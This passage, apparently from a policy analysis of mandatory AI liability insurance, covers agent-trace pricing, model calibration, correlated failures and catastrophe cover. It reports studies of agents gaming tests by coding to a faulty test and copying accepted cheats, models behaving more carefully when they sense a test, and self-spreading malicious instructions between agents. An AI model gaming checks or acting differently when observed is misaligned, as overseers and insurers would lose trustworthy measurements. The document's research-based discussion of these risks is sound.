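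More testing would not help an insurer price rare disasters. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a faulty update misdirects a full day's payments, costing $4 million. This adds $4,000 to the expected loss and raises the premium to $48,600. If the chance is 1 in 100 instead, the premium should be $121,500. Testing today's version on ordinary invoices can't show which chance is right, because the update doesn't exist yet.

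A deductible makes the premium depend even more on the probability of a faulty update, which nobody has measured. With a deductible of $10,000 per claim, the insurer would pay nothing for the ordinary errors, since no single payment exceeds $5,000. Almost all of its risk would come from the faulty update, and the premium would be about $8,000 or $81,000 depending on that probability. Performance evaluations are most useful for pricing small, frequent losses, which companies can often afford to bear themselves.

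### Pricing from an agent's logs

Xu and colleagues use the record of what an agent did, called a *trace*, to estimate the expected loss from each task. Their program classifies every action in the trace, for example as reading, writing, deleting or paying. It then scores each action on how many files or people it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened, and how strong the trace would be as evidence that the agent caused the harm. It multiplies the weighted total of these scores by a score for irreversibility, so an action that only reads a file scores zero.

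A session's score combines the average action with the most dangerous ones, so that a hundred harmless reads don't mask one deletion. A second formula converts this score into a probability of loss. The expected claim is that probability multiplied by the amount at stake, after applying the policy's deductible and limit.

In one worked example, a coding agent has to fix how a program reads dates and then update a live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing. The ninth overwrites live records without a trial run and accounts for most of the session's risk score of 0.29, which translates to a 22.1% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Adding a charge for the worst outcomes and a small fee brings the premium to $12,324.

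Few companies would pay $12,324 to insure $29,200 for one task when they could buy a human review for about $80, the price Xu and colleagues assume for this kind of customer. The insurer also has to quote a price before the log is finished, so it must set premiums from earlier sessions and use the live log to decide when to stop the agent. In the example, a 15% limit on the chance of loss would have stopped the database update.

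The tests of the method used 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real logs from coding agents. In the simulation, charging everybody the same price gave an average premium error of $17,700, and pricing by trace cut it to $569. But the simulation generated each trace from the same hidden failure rate that the method estimates, which partly guaranteed a good result. On a separate set of 5,000 real coding logs, the risk score ranked a worse session as riskier than a better one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

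Accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses. On the real logs, a rule that called for a review only when it was worth the cost cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, while sending fewer than one session in five to review. This reduction was calculated from an assumption about how much loss each review would prevent. Real reviewers might prevent much less, since Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands.

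An expert reviewed 300 of the program's labels and accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues present their results as evidence about which pricing methods work better, not as rates an insurer could charge.

In their simulation, low-risk customers stopped buying when everyone was charged the same price, which left the insurer with riskier customers and pushed the price up further. Compulsory insurance would keep low-risk customers in the market unless they gave up using agents, but they would still pay too much. Accurate prices therefore matter even more under a mandate than in a voluntary market.

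### When the law requires cover that insurers exclude

A badly drafted mandate might change very little. If a statute only required "$10 million of liability insurance", a company could buy a general liability policy with the CG 40 47 exclusion attached and show the regulator the insurance certificate. A guest burned by the company's robot might get nothing from the insurer. To prevent this, the law would have to list the losses a policy must cover and forbid exclusions that defeat the mandate's purpose. It could also make the insurer pay the victim first and recover the money from a policyholder who broke the terms, somewhat as British law does for self-driving cars.

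If the law forbids exclusions, an insurer that can't price a risk may leave the market, and the mandate then becomes the ban that Faure and Li warned about. A legislature could reduce this danger by starting with threats that several insurers already cover, such as false outputs, and with limits they already offer. It could add threats and raise the limits as the market grows. According to Trout and colleagues, Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the cover that exclusions remove. A mandate would add to that demand.

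Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by a failure in the underlying model, because one failure could affect thousands of customers. If the law allowed this exclusion, the bookkeeping company's insurer could refuse to pay whenever a model failure caused the loss, and the clients would depend on the bookkeeper's own money or a claim against the developer. The law could forbid the exclusion, but the insurer would then have to carry a risk that it can't easily spread.

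Trout and colleagues also admit that, unless the customer kept proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model failed or the customer set it up incorrectly. An investigator might have to run the same request on the model without the customer's software and see whether the error recurs. A law that allowed the exclusion should therefore require the insurer to prove that the model was at fault, and to pay the victim in the meantime.

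## What cover is needed when an AI system is less reliable than believed?

The premium for the payment agent in the previous section depended on an error rate from a test, and that rate could be wrong. Whether an insurer pays for the resulting loss depends on what caused the mistake, because "calibration failure" is not a standard policy term.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to decide refund requests for online shops. The system makes 200,000 decisions a year, and each wrong one costs a shop $400. Everyone expects the shops to lose money on 0.5% of decisions, but they lose money on 2%. This could happen in three ways.

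The system's confidence may be too high. The company might send a clerk every decision that the system rates less than 90% likely to be right. If it rates many wrong refunds 98% likely to be right, the clerk never sees them.

The developer's stated error rate may be too low. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) simulates an underwriter with imperfect information, using a formula that also shows how a developer could go wrong:

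estimated rate = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp

Here p is the true failure rate, fn is the share of failures that a check misses, and fp is the share of good decisions that it wrongly counts as failures. If the developer's check misses 80% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags one good decision in 1,000, a true error rate of 2% looks like 0.5%.

Finally, the company may give the system more autonomy than its record supports. Suppose the developer correctly reported a 2% error rate, but clerks checked every refund and caught three quarters of the errors, so the shops lost money on only 0.5% of decisions. If the company concludes from that record that the clerks are unnecessary and removes them, the shops will lose money on 2% of decisions, although the system hasn't changed. A regulator that puts a system in too lenient a stage makes the same mistake for every company that uses it.

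### How well calibrated are AI systems?

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its results. Of the actions it rates 95% likely to be right, about 95% should be right. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts decisions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the number of decisions, n_b is the number in bin b, and the other two terms are the share of decisions in bin b that were right and the average confidence in that bin. Suppose the refund system makes 800 decisions with 95% confidence and gets 98% of them right, and makes 200 with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points.

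If both groups fall into one bin from 90% to 100%, the excess caution in one group offsets most of the overconfidence in the other, and the ECE drops to 1.6 points. A policy or law that used this measure would therefore have to fix the bins in advance. Partly because the ECE depends on the bins, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) preferred, in *ConfidenceBench*, a score based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome for each answer.

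Coding agents have overestimated how likely their work is to be correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked an agent built on the same model how likely each finished fix was to be correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77%, but 22% of the fixes worked. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, and 35% of the fixes worked.

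The gap was also large in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average forecast on the 87 usable problems was 61.7%. It solved nine, which is impressive for open problems but only 10.3% of the total, and its expected calibration error was 51 points. Selecting problems with high forecasts probably widened the gap, because it favours problems where the forecast was too high. The forecasts did help rank the problems, as the 17 with the highest forecasts included four of the nine solved.

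Office work is closer to what most insurers will see. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated all 123 of its answers at least 90% likely to be right, but 21 were wrong. A company that sent answers rated below 90% to a clerk would have sent none of them. Fable 5 rated 26 answers below 90%, including eight of its 13 errors. Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in its most confident answers, but it became slightly overconfident when Sánchez added irrelevant documents, so results obtained with only relevant documents may not carry over to a real archive. Sánchez's automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong, which probably exaggerates the overconfidence.

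*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that the recent ones were noticeably better calibrated. But on general-assistant tasks, the models' confidence had not become much better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it had become worse. Separating successes from failures matters more to the refund company than calibration does. A system that is right 98% of the time and reports 98% confidence in every decision is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk choose which decisions to check.

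A company can correct overconfidence with statistics from past results. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, a standard correction cut GPT's calibration error from 42 points to one. But it could not make the scores better at ranking correct fixes above faulty ones, which they had done only 58% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that agents' confidence can help rank cases but is not a usable probability until it is recalibrated. Training may do more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for confidence that matched the outcome. They got better at predicting early on which tasks they would fail, but not at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail.

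An insurer shouldn't estimate a system's error rate from the system's confidence. It could still give credit for a rule that sends doubtful decisions to a clerk, after testing how many errors the rule catches in the customer's own cases.

### What a wrong error rate does to the premium

At an error rate of 0.5%, the refund system makes 1,000 errors a year, which cost $400,000. If the insurer keeps 40% of the premium for expenses and profit and makes no other adjustments, the premium formula from the previous section gives about $667,000.

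| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that cost a shop money | 0.5% | 2% |
| Errors a year | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Yearly loss at $400 each | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| Premium that would have been right | $667,000 | $2.67 million |

If the policy pays for every error, the insurer collects $667,000 and pays out $1.6 million, so it loses $933,000 before expenses. The premium runs out after 1,667 errors, or about five months. If the policy has a yearly limit of $1 million, the insured company has to pay the other $600,000 itself.

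Insuring more companies makes up for understated error rates only if some of the companies overstate theirs. But developers have a commercial reason to understate error rates, and customers who share one faulty model will all underestimate theirs at the same time.

The mistake is easy to detect, however. In a random sample of 1,000 decisions, a reviewer would expect about five errors at the stated rate and 20 at the true one, and chance would rarely account for a gap that large. The insurer could learn the true rate within weeks if someone checked decisions as they were made instead of waiting for shops to complain.

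### Which policy would pay?

When an AI system is less reliable than believed, frequent small errors can add up to a large loss. Munich Re describes its AI insurance as suited to such errors. In a *performance guarantee*, the developer promises its customer a certain level of accuracy, and an insurer backs the promise. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its aiSure policies pay out even if no one is legally liable, and the premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is. Munich Re estimates the chance of underperformance from past data.

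If the developer had promised $400 for every error beyond a 0.5% error rate, the guarantee would pay $1.2 million for 3,000 errors. That is well within the €15 million that Mosaic, another insurer, offers AI developers through a partnership with Munich Re. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the accuracy threshold is set separately for each customer.

The money would go to the refund company, which might not pass it on to the shops. Munich Re also sells cover for a company's own losses from AI it uses, which has the same drawback. A law meant to protect third parties would have to either require the refund company to pass the money on or give the shops a direct claim.

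Professional liability insurance, such as the technology E&O policies in the previous section, pays when the refund company owes the shops damages. The company could argue that it reasonably relied on the developer's figure and owes nothing. Even if it lost that argument, the insurer would pay nothing on 4,000 separate claims of $400 if the deductible were $10,000 per claim. If the policy treats errors with a common cause as one claim, the insurer deducts $10,000 once and owes $1.59 million, or the policy limit if that is lower.

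Product liability insurance usually covers injury and property damage, so it would probably pay nothing for wrong refunds. This insurance would matter more if people made the same mistake about the reliability of a system that doses drugs.

Another option is excess cover that applies only when testing finds a shortfall in reliability. A hypothetical policy might pay losses above $800,000 a year if an independent sample finds that more than 1% of decisions cost shops money. It would pay $800,000 in this case.

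| Cover | If the developer's rate was wrong | If the company dropped its clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Performance guarantee | $1.2 million, to the refund company | Nothing, since the system performs as promised |
| Professional liability | Up to $1.59 million, if the company is liable | The same, and fault is easier to show |
| Product liability | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Excess cover above $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |

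The excess cover might not pay out if its trigger is worded as "drift". Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish a change in the inputs a model receives from a change in the relationship it is trying to predict. The refund system would face the first if the shops started selling electronics, and the second if fraudsters changed their methods. But if its error rate had been 2% from the first day, neither kind of drift would have occurred. The trigger should therefore compare the measured error rate with the stated one, whether or not performance has changed.

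No single policy in the table covers every case, so a mandate could combine professional liability cover for the refund company with a guarantee from the developer. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* similarly describes the Mosaic product as an addition to cyber and E&O policies, which still cover outages, data breaches and negligent deployment.

### What the parties would argue about

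Insurers generally refuse to pay for problems that the customer already knew about. If the developer had found a 2% error rate in an internal test a month before it bought cover, the insurer would have a good case for refusing to pay. But every AI system has known errors, so a broad exclusion for "known defects" could remove all the cover. The exclusion should apply only if the developer knew that the error rate was higher than it had stated.

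A similar dispute could arise over the application form. "Our system made 50 errors in 10,000 test cases" may be true even if the test was poor, whereas "our system's error rate is 0.5%" is false. In many legal systems, the insurer can cancel the policy from the start over a serious misstatement, and the shops would then get no payout. The pay-first rule suggested in the previous section should therefore cover misstatements too.

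Checking applicants' answers before issuing cover would avoid much of this. The consultant Joerg Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that cyber insurers used to ask applicants whether they used multi-factor login. Many said yes, but Proeve says that half the time they had not set it up properly. Proeve adds that insurers base ordinary technology E&O policies on facts such as revenue and headcount, without testing the model. An insurer may prefer not to test it, because it could face a claim if it found a weakness and did nothing.

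Software updates during the policy make the stated error rate out of date. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software that reactivated old code, and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah use the case to show how fast harm spreads when a system acts without effective checks. A test at the start of the policy year would not have caught this failure. The insurer could require notice and a new test before any major update, but the refund company may not find out when its supplier changes the model. Trout and colleagues recommend regular evaluations throughout the policy, which would catch gradual changes but not a failure as fast as Knight Capital's.

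The parties may not agree on the error rate. When Sánchez checked the automatic grader, accepting equivalent ways of writing an answer, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", changed 46 answers from wrong to right. That is about 3% of the answers, twice the gap between 0.5% and 2%. A policy with an error-rate trigger should therefore specify which cases to sample, what counts as an error and who decides. Proeve argues for an independent evaluator, because an insurer that runs the tests has a stake in the result.

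### Systems that behave differently under test

All of these covers depend on tests, and a test is useful only if the system behaves the same way outside it. A model that recognises a test may act more carefully than it would in actual use. The measured failure rate would then be too low, and so would the premium based on it.

In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on tests of models before their release, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than expected. This matters because an insurer that can't rely on tests has to rely more on monitoring AI systems in daily use.

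A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its score. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt models into cheating, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. An insurer who priced Fable 5.2's behaviour from the 7% rate would charge about a fifth of what the 34% rate warranted. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and a single contrived task can't show how often models behave this way in business.

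In Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a reviewer with access to the model's internal activity found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. An insurer would need that estimate to correct a test score.

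The problem is probably smaller for honest mistakes. A system that misreads a blurred receipt will misread it whether or not it suspects a test, though it might check its work more often if it does. The problem is greater for actions such as hiding a failure or using a forbidden account. Insurers should price the risk of such actions mainly from records of real work, and treat a clean test result as weak evidence that the system won't take them.

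### What a stage-based rule could do after a shortfall

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, because a system that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* suggests insuring low-risk uses first and widening cover as insurers gather data. A law could also narrow cover back towards low-risk uses when a system does worse than its stated record.

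For the refund system, an independent reviewer could check 1,000 random decisions each month. The reviewer would find 12 or more errors in fewer than one month in 100 if the stated error rate of 0.5% is right, but almost every month if the true rate is 2%. Finding that many could automatically move the system down a stage, so that clerks had to approve its refunds again. If the clerks caught three quarters of the errors, the expected loss would return to $400,000 a year.

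The alternative is to let the system keep its autonomy and require more cover. If the law required cover of twice the expected yearly loss, the required cover would rise from $800,000 to $3.2 million. Such a multiple is reasonable for frequent small errors but not for rare disasters. If the insurer paid for every error, the premium would rise by about $2 million. Clerks would cost $1 million a year at $5 per decision, so the company would probably choose them.

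Lowering the system's autonomy should come before increasing its cover, because more cover takes time to arrange and an insurer may refuse to sell it to a company that has just failed a check. The system could regain its autonomy after several good months or a successful repair. Monthly sampling is too slow for systems that can lose large sums in an hour, so the rule would also have to require software that stops the system when losses or unusual actions pass a limit.

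A rule like this gives companies a reason not to look for their own errors. The regulator could counter that by having the reviewer choose the sample and treating a missing report as a failed one. It could also be more lenient with a company that reports a shortfall before the reviewer finds it.

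## What cover is needed when one failure harms many at once?

An insurer can promise far more money than it holds because its customers rarely all claim in the same year. Suppose it has 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It expects 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, the total usually stays close to that figure, and even a year so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years costs about $126 million.

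If there is also a 1% yearly chance that a shared fault, such as a bad update to an AI model, hits half of the policyholders at once, expected yearly claims rise by only $50 million, or 1% of the $5 billion in claims the fault would cause. But because the fault occurs once in 100 years on average, claims in a 1-in-200 year rise to about $5 billion.

| | Independent losses only | With the shared fault |
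|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly claims | $100 million | $150 million |
| Cost of a 1-in-200 year | $126 million | About $5 billion |
| Risk capital beyond expected claims | $26 million | About $4.9 billion |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | About $10,200 | About $54,000 |

The last row assumes investors want a return of 8% a year on the capital they put up. Each customer's expected loss rises by half, but the premium rises more than fivefold, because customers also have to pay the return on billions of dollars that the insurer will not need in 99 years out of 100.

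The 1-in-200 test can also miss catastrophic losses whose yearly chance is below 0.5%. If the yearly chance of the shared fault were 0.4% instead of 1%, the 1-in-200 year would cost only about $130 million, and the insurer could pass the test with almost nothing set aside for a $5 billion loss. Nobody can estimate the chance of a bad model update precisely enough to tell 0.4% from 1%. A regulator should therefore also ask whether the insurer would survive particular disasters, however unlikely they seem. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to write such scenarios for AI, with loss estimates, as they already do for cyberattacks.

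### Why more customers don't help

The usual remedy for bad luck in insurance is to sell more policies. Xu and colleagues show why this fails against a shared fault. Let q be the yearly chance of the fault, μ₀ the average claim per customer in an ordinary year, and μ₁ the average in a year with the fault. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

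This expression does not depend on the number of customers, so adding customers cannot reduce it. In the example, μ₀ is $10,000 and μ₁ is about $505,000. Ordinary luck gives the average claim per customer a standard deviation of about $1,000 with 10,000 customers and about $100 with a million. The shared fault alone gives it a standard deviation of about $49,000 in both cases.

They also prove that if an insurer's assets per customer stay below μ₁ by some fixed margin, its yearly chance of ruin is at least q once it has enough customers. Here, an insurer with less than about $505,000 per customer would face at least a 1% chance of ruin every year, however fast it grew.

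In another of their illustrations, the fault again has a 1% yearly chance and costs $50,000 per customer. It adds $50 million to expected yearly claims if a provider has 100,000 customers, $500 million if it has a million, and $5 billion if it has 10 million. These figures are averages over years with and without the fault. In a year when the fault occurs, the bill would be 100 times larger, or $500 billion for the largest provider. Private insurers probably could not carry a loss above about $50 billion.

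Insurers can charge extra to cover very bad years, but this drives customers away. Xu and colleagues simulated an insurer that had to pay claims and running costs out of a single year's premiums. With a simple pricing formula that discounted premiums for collateral, the insurer had enough money in at most 4.5% of runs. Adding a heavy charge for the worst outcomes raised that to 79.8%, but only about half of the simulated tasks were still worth insuring.

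### Where AI losses could pile up

The most obvious shared dependence is on model suppliers. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering and agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A similar change that made a model worse at reading invoices could affect thousands of businesses before anyone reversed it.

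Trout and colleagues mention two things that limit this danger. Each provider runs several kinds of model, which fail in different ways, and most companies that build products on these models keep a backup from another provider. Backups should work well in an outage, because software can easily detect that a model has stopped answering. They are less useful when a model keeps answering but is slightly wrong, because the software gets no signal to switch.

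Companies that use different models can also share a weakness. Three cloud providers supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. On Salesforce's Agentforce platform, researchers found a flaw that affected every agent and could have leaked customers' data. Malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next could affect nearly all agents at once, as could a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. When Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026, researchers had only demonstrated such attacks, and none had caused a major loss. Developers also replace much of this software every few months, which gives hidden flaws less time to build up.

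The shared cause may even be a court ruling, since a single appeal decision that widened developers' liability would immediately increase the expected claims on thousands of policies. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability market close to collapse in the 1980s.

All of these are accumulation risks, but a failure can also spread between connected systems or reinforce itself, which is called *systemic risk*. In early 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes through similar loops. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people worldwide work full-time on studying such failures among AI agents.

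Some judge accumulation risk from AI, the risk that one failure causes many losses at once, to be low for now or manageable through exclusions. Leung and colleagues are more pessimistic about dependence on a few model providers. They argue that losses from a provider's failure are not independent, have no clear maximum, and would require a higher premium than anyone would pay. Unlike a hurricane, which also harms many customers at once, a faulty model has no visible trigger or measurable strength.

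These views differ less than they seem to. Insurers face little risk partly because they exclude these losses or sell limits in the tens of millions, so their customers and the people those customers harm bear the rest. If a mandate required insurers to take back that risk, it would soon look less manageable.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that bad behaviour can spread among agents. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

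Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each piece labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

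Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

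Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the cheat was already marked as accepted.

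Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

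An insurer that tested this model alone would find a cheating rate of 7%, far below the 94% rate when agents can see each other's work. Evaluators should therefore test agents in the kind of team they will work in. An insurer could also require hidden tests before a system marks any work as accepted, as Vaid recommends.

It is much less clear that cheating would spread between insured companies. The agents in each network could see each other's work directly, as agents inside one company might. Cheating that spread within one company could produce a very large claim, but mostly on that company's policy. It would cause claims on many policies only if it crossed between companies, for instance through a public code library, and Vaid did not test that.

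The experiments also did not measure any financial loss. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

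The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A company might therefore slow the spread by mixing models, although each of Vaid's networks used only one. Choosing a particular model isn't a dependable safeguard, since another study Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

### What insurers can do

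The table uses the first example to compare ways of dealing with a shared fault that costs 5,000 policyholders $1 million each. It leaves out the year's ordinary claims.

| Arrangement | Insurers pay | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover of $1 million per policy | $5 billion | Nothing |
| Exclusion for failures of the underlying model | Nothing | $5 billion |
| Yearly limit of $200,000 per policy | $1 billion | $4 billion |
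| Cap of $500 million for any one model failure, across all policies | $500 million | $4.5 billion |
| Exclusion, plus a $300 million policy held by the model's provider | $300 million | $4.7 billion |
| Full cover, with the 5,000 customers spread evenly over five models | $1 billion | Nothing |

An *aggregate limit*, the most a policy pays in a year, protects the insurer only if it is low, and a low limit also restricts payouts for ordinary accidents that the insurer could easily have covered. A cap on each model failure is better targeted because it leaves full cover in place for isolated mistakes, but victims of a shared fault would receive only 10% of what they are owed.

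Spreading customers over several models is the only arrangement in the table that makes the disaster smaller. If the five models fail independently, each with a 1% yearly chance, expected claims stay the same, but claims in a 1-in-200 year fall from $5 billion to about $1.1 billion. Bad years come about five times as often but cost a fifth as much, which makes them much easier to insure.

An insurer can only do this if it knows which models its customers use. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same providers, cloud companies or tools. Munich Re's performance guarantees may offer a partial precedent. Leung and colleagues infer from its public materials that regular customer reports let it spot a cluster of failures early, while a limit on each guarantee contains the cost. But even with perfect tracking, there would be no more providers to spread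 the risk across. One insurer could turn away customers who use the most popular model, but if the law requires everyone to buy cover, another insurer has to take them. Premium discounts for the safest model would also draw more customers to it, which would increase the shared exposure.

Insurers also need to agree on what counts as one event. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Suppose a faulty model makes a bookkeeping company misdirect $20,000 from each of 500 clients, a total of $10 million. The company's policy has a deductible of $10,000 per event and limits of $1 million per event and $10 million per year. The insurer pays $1 million if this counts as one event, but $5 million ($10,000 per client) if it counts as 500. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify what links losses, for example whether similar errors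 from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

Cover held by the model's provider puts the cost on the company best able to prevent the fault. The provider's insurer would also examine one model closely instead of asking thousands of customers about it. The difficulty is getting enough cover. The $300 million in the table is roughly OpenAI's reported cover, and Leung and colleagues think providers will not accept open-ended liability for everything their customers do. They found no publicly described product that covers one model failure across many insurers' customers.

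Technical measures could reduce the losses. Trout and colleagues propose circuit breakers that slow or isolate groups of agents behaving abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading, and firewalls that stop malicious instructions from passing between companies. No single insurer has enough reason to pay for these measures, because its competitors would benefit too. They therefore suggest a joint research body, like the one American insurers set up for car safety.

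### Insured on paper

Excluding model failures from policies does the most damage to an insurance mandate. Suppose the law requires 400 bookkeeping companies to carry $10 million of cover each, all of them run payment agents on the same model, and every policy excludes model failures. If one company sets up its agent badly and misdirects $10 million, its insurer pays. But if a faulty model update makes all 400 agents misdirect $10 million each on the same day, the insurers pay nothing towards the $4 billion of losses, even though every company has a valid insurance certificate.

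A typical company might have $500,000 of its own and could recover $60,000 from the provider, as in the earlier example. Its clients would get back less than six cents on the dollar. They could try suing the provider directly, alongside the clients of 399 other companies.

Requiring the insurer to prove that the model was at fault before applying the exclusion can help policyholders after an isolated error. It doesn't help when 400 unrelated companies fail in the same way on the same day, because the cause is then fairly obvious, which makes the exclusion easiest to enforce when the most people need the cover.

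Making insurers pay victims first would protect the clients, but the insurers would have to recover $4 billion from 400 nearly bankrupt bookkeepers, so in practice they would bear the loss themselves. A regulator that adopted this rule should make insurers hold capital as if the exclusion did not exist, or the first shared fault could bankrupt them too.

Tying cover to autonomy makes the problem larger, because the agents that need the highest limits are the least supervised, so their owners are the least likely to notice a faulty update in time. Each company's required cover may look reasonable by itself, but the total is far more than insurers could pay at once.

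Forbidding the exclusion outright would bring back the capital problem in the first table. A better rule would let a deployer's policy exclude model failures only to the extent that other cover pays for the same losses and lets victims claim from it directly. That cover could be the provider's own policy or a common fund. The law would also have to define model failure the same way for both the deployer's policy and the other cover, so that victims were not left with losses that neither paid for. Insurers would have to report which models their customers depend on.

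A fund could be cheap in the long run but would start with too little money to cover a large loss. In the first example, a levy of $5,000 a year on each of the 10,000 policyholders would raise $50 million a year, which matches the expected cost of the shared fault. After ten years the fund would hold $500 million before interest, but the loss could be $5 billion. Until the fund had grown enough, someone, probably a government, would have to guarantee the rest.

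## Can insurers price a catastrophe caused by a highly capable AI?

Insurers already handle smaller versions of a faulty update that hits thousands of businesses. It is much less clear what they should charge for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, or for a system that escapes its developer's control. People who call such disasters uninsurable may mean that nobody can estimate their probability, that no insurer will quote a price, or that no insurer has enough money to pay the claims.

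Estimating the risk, pricing it and being able to pay the claim are separate problems, and solving one doesn't solve the others. Everyone knows the odds of a coin toss, but no insurer could pay out $1 trillion on one. An insurer that has no idea how likely a disaster is can still quote a price by charging enough to feel safe. A company with $100 billion in cash could pay a $10 billion claim even if nobody had ever estimated or priced the risk.

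### The industry's checklist

According to CSIS, insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in a 1982 book. Generative AI failed three of them in the Geneva Association's assessment, whose summary lists the three as the largest possible loss, the average loss and the information gap between insurer and customer.

The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and it considered only risks to businesses, not harm to society at large. The last column of the table, which is not part of the association's assessment, applies the same criteria to a hypothetical policy that pays a developer's liabilities of up to $10 billion after a catastrophe.

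| Criterion | Generative AI in business | A $10 billion catastrophe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Hard to judge without systematic testing | Not random if an attacker picks the moment |
| Largest possible loss | Violation: bad code could disrupt services on a massive scale | The insurer's loss stops at $10 billion, but the victims' may not |
| Average loss | Violation: misinformation or fines can be very costly | Possibly billions of dollars per claim |
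| Frequency of losses | Too little data now, probably enough in the medium term | Too few losses to learn from, one hopes, for ever |
| Information gap | Violation: insurers struggle to check customers' safeguards | Only a few developers to check, but their systems are harder to understand |
| Adequate premium | Perhaps too expensive for small businesses | Probably over $800 million a year, as shown below |
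| Acceptable limit | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits | Far above the limits now on sale |
| Public policy | Harmful or biased content may make cover unacceptable | Cover must not become a licence to take the risk |
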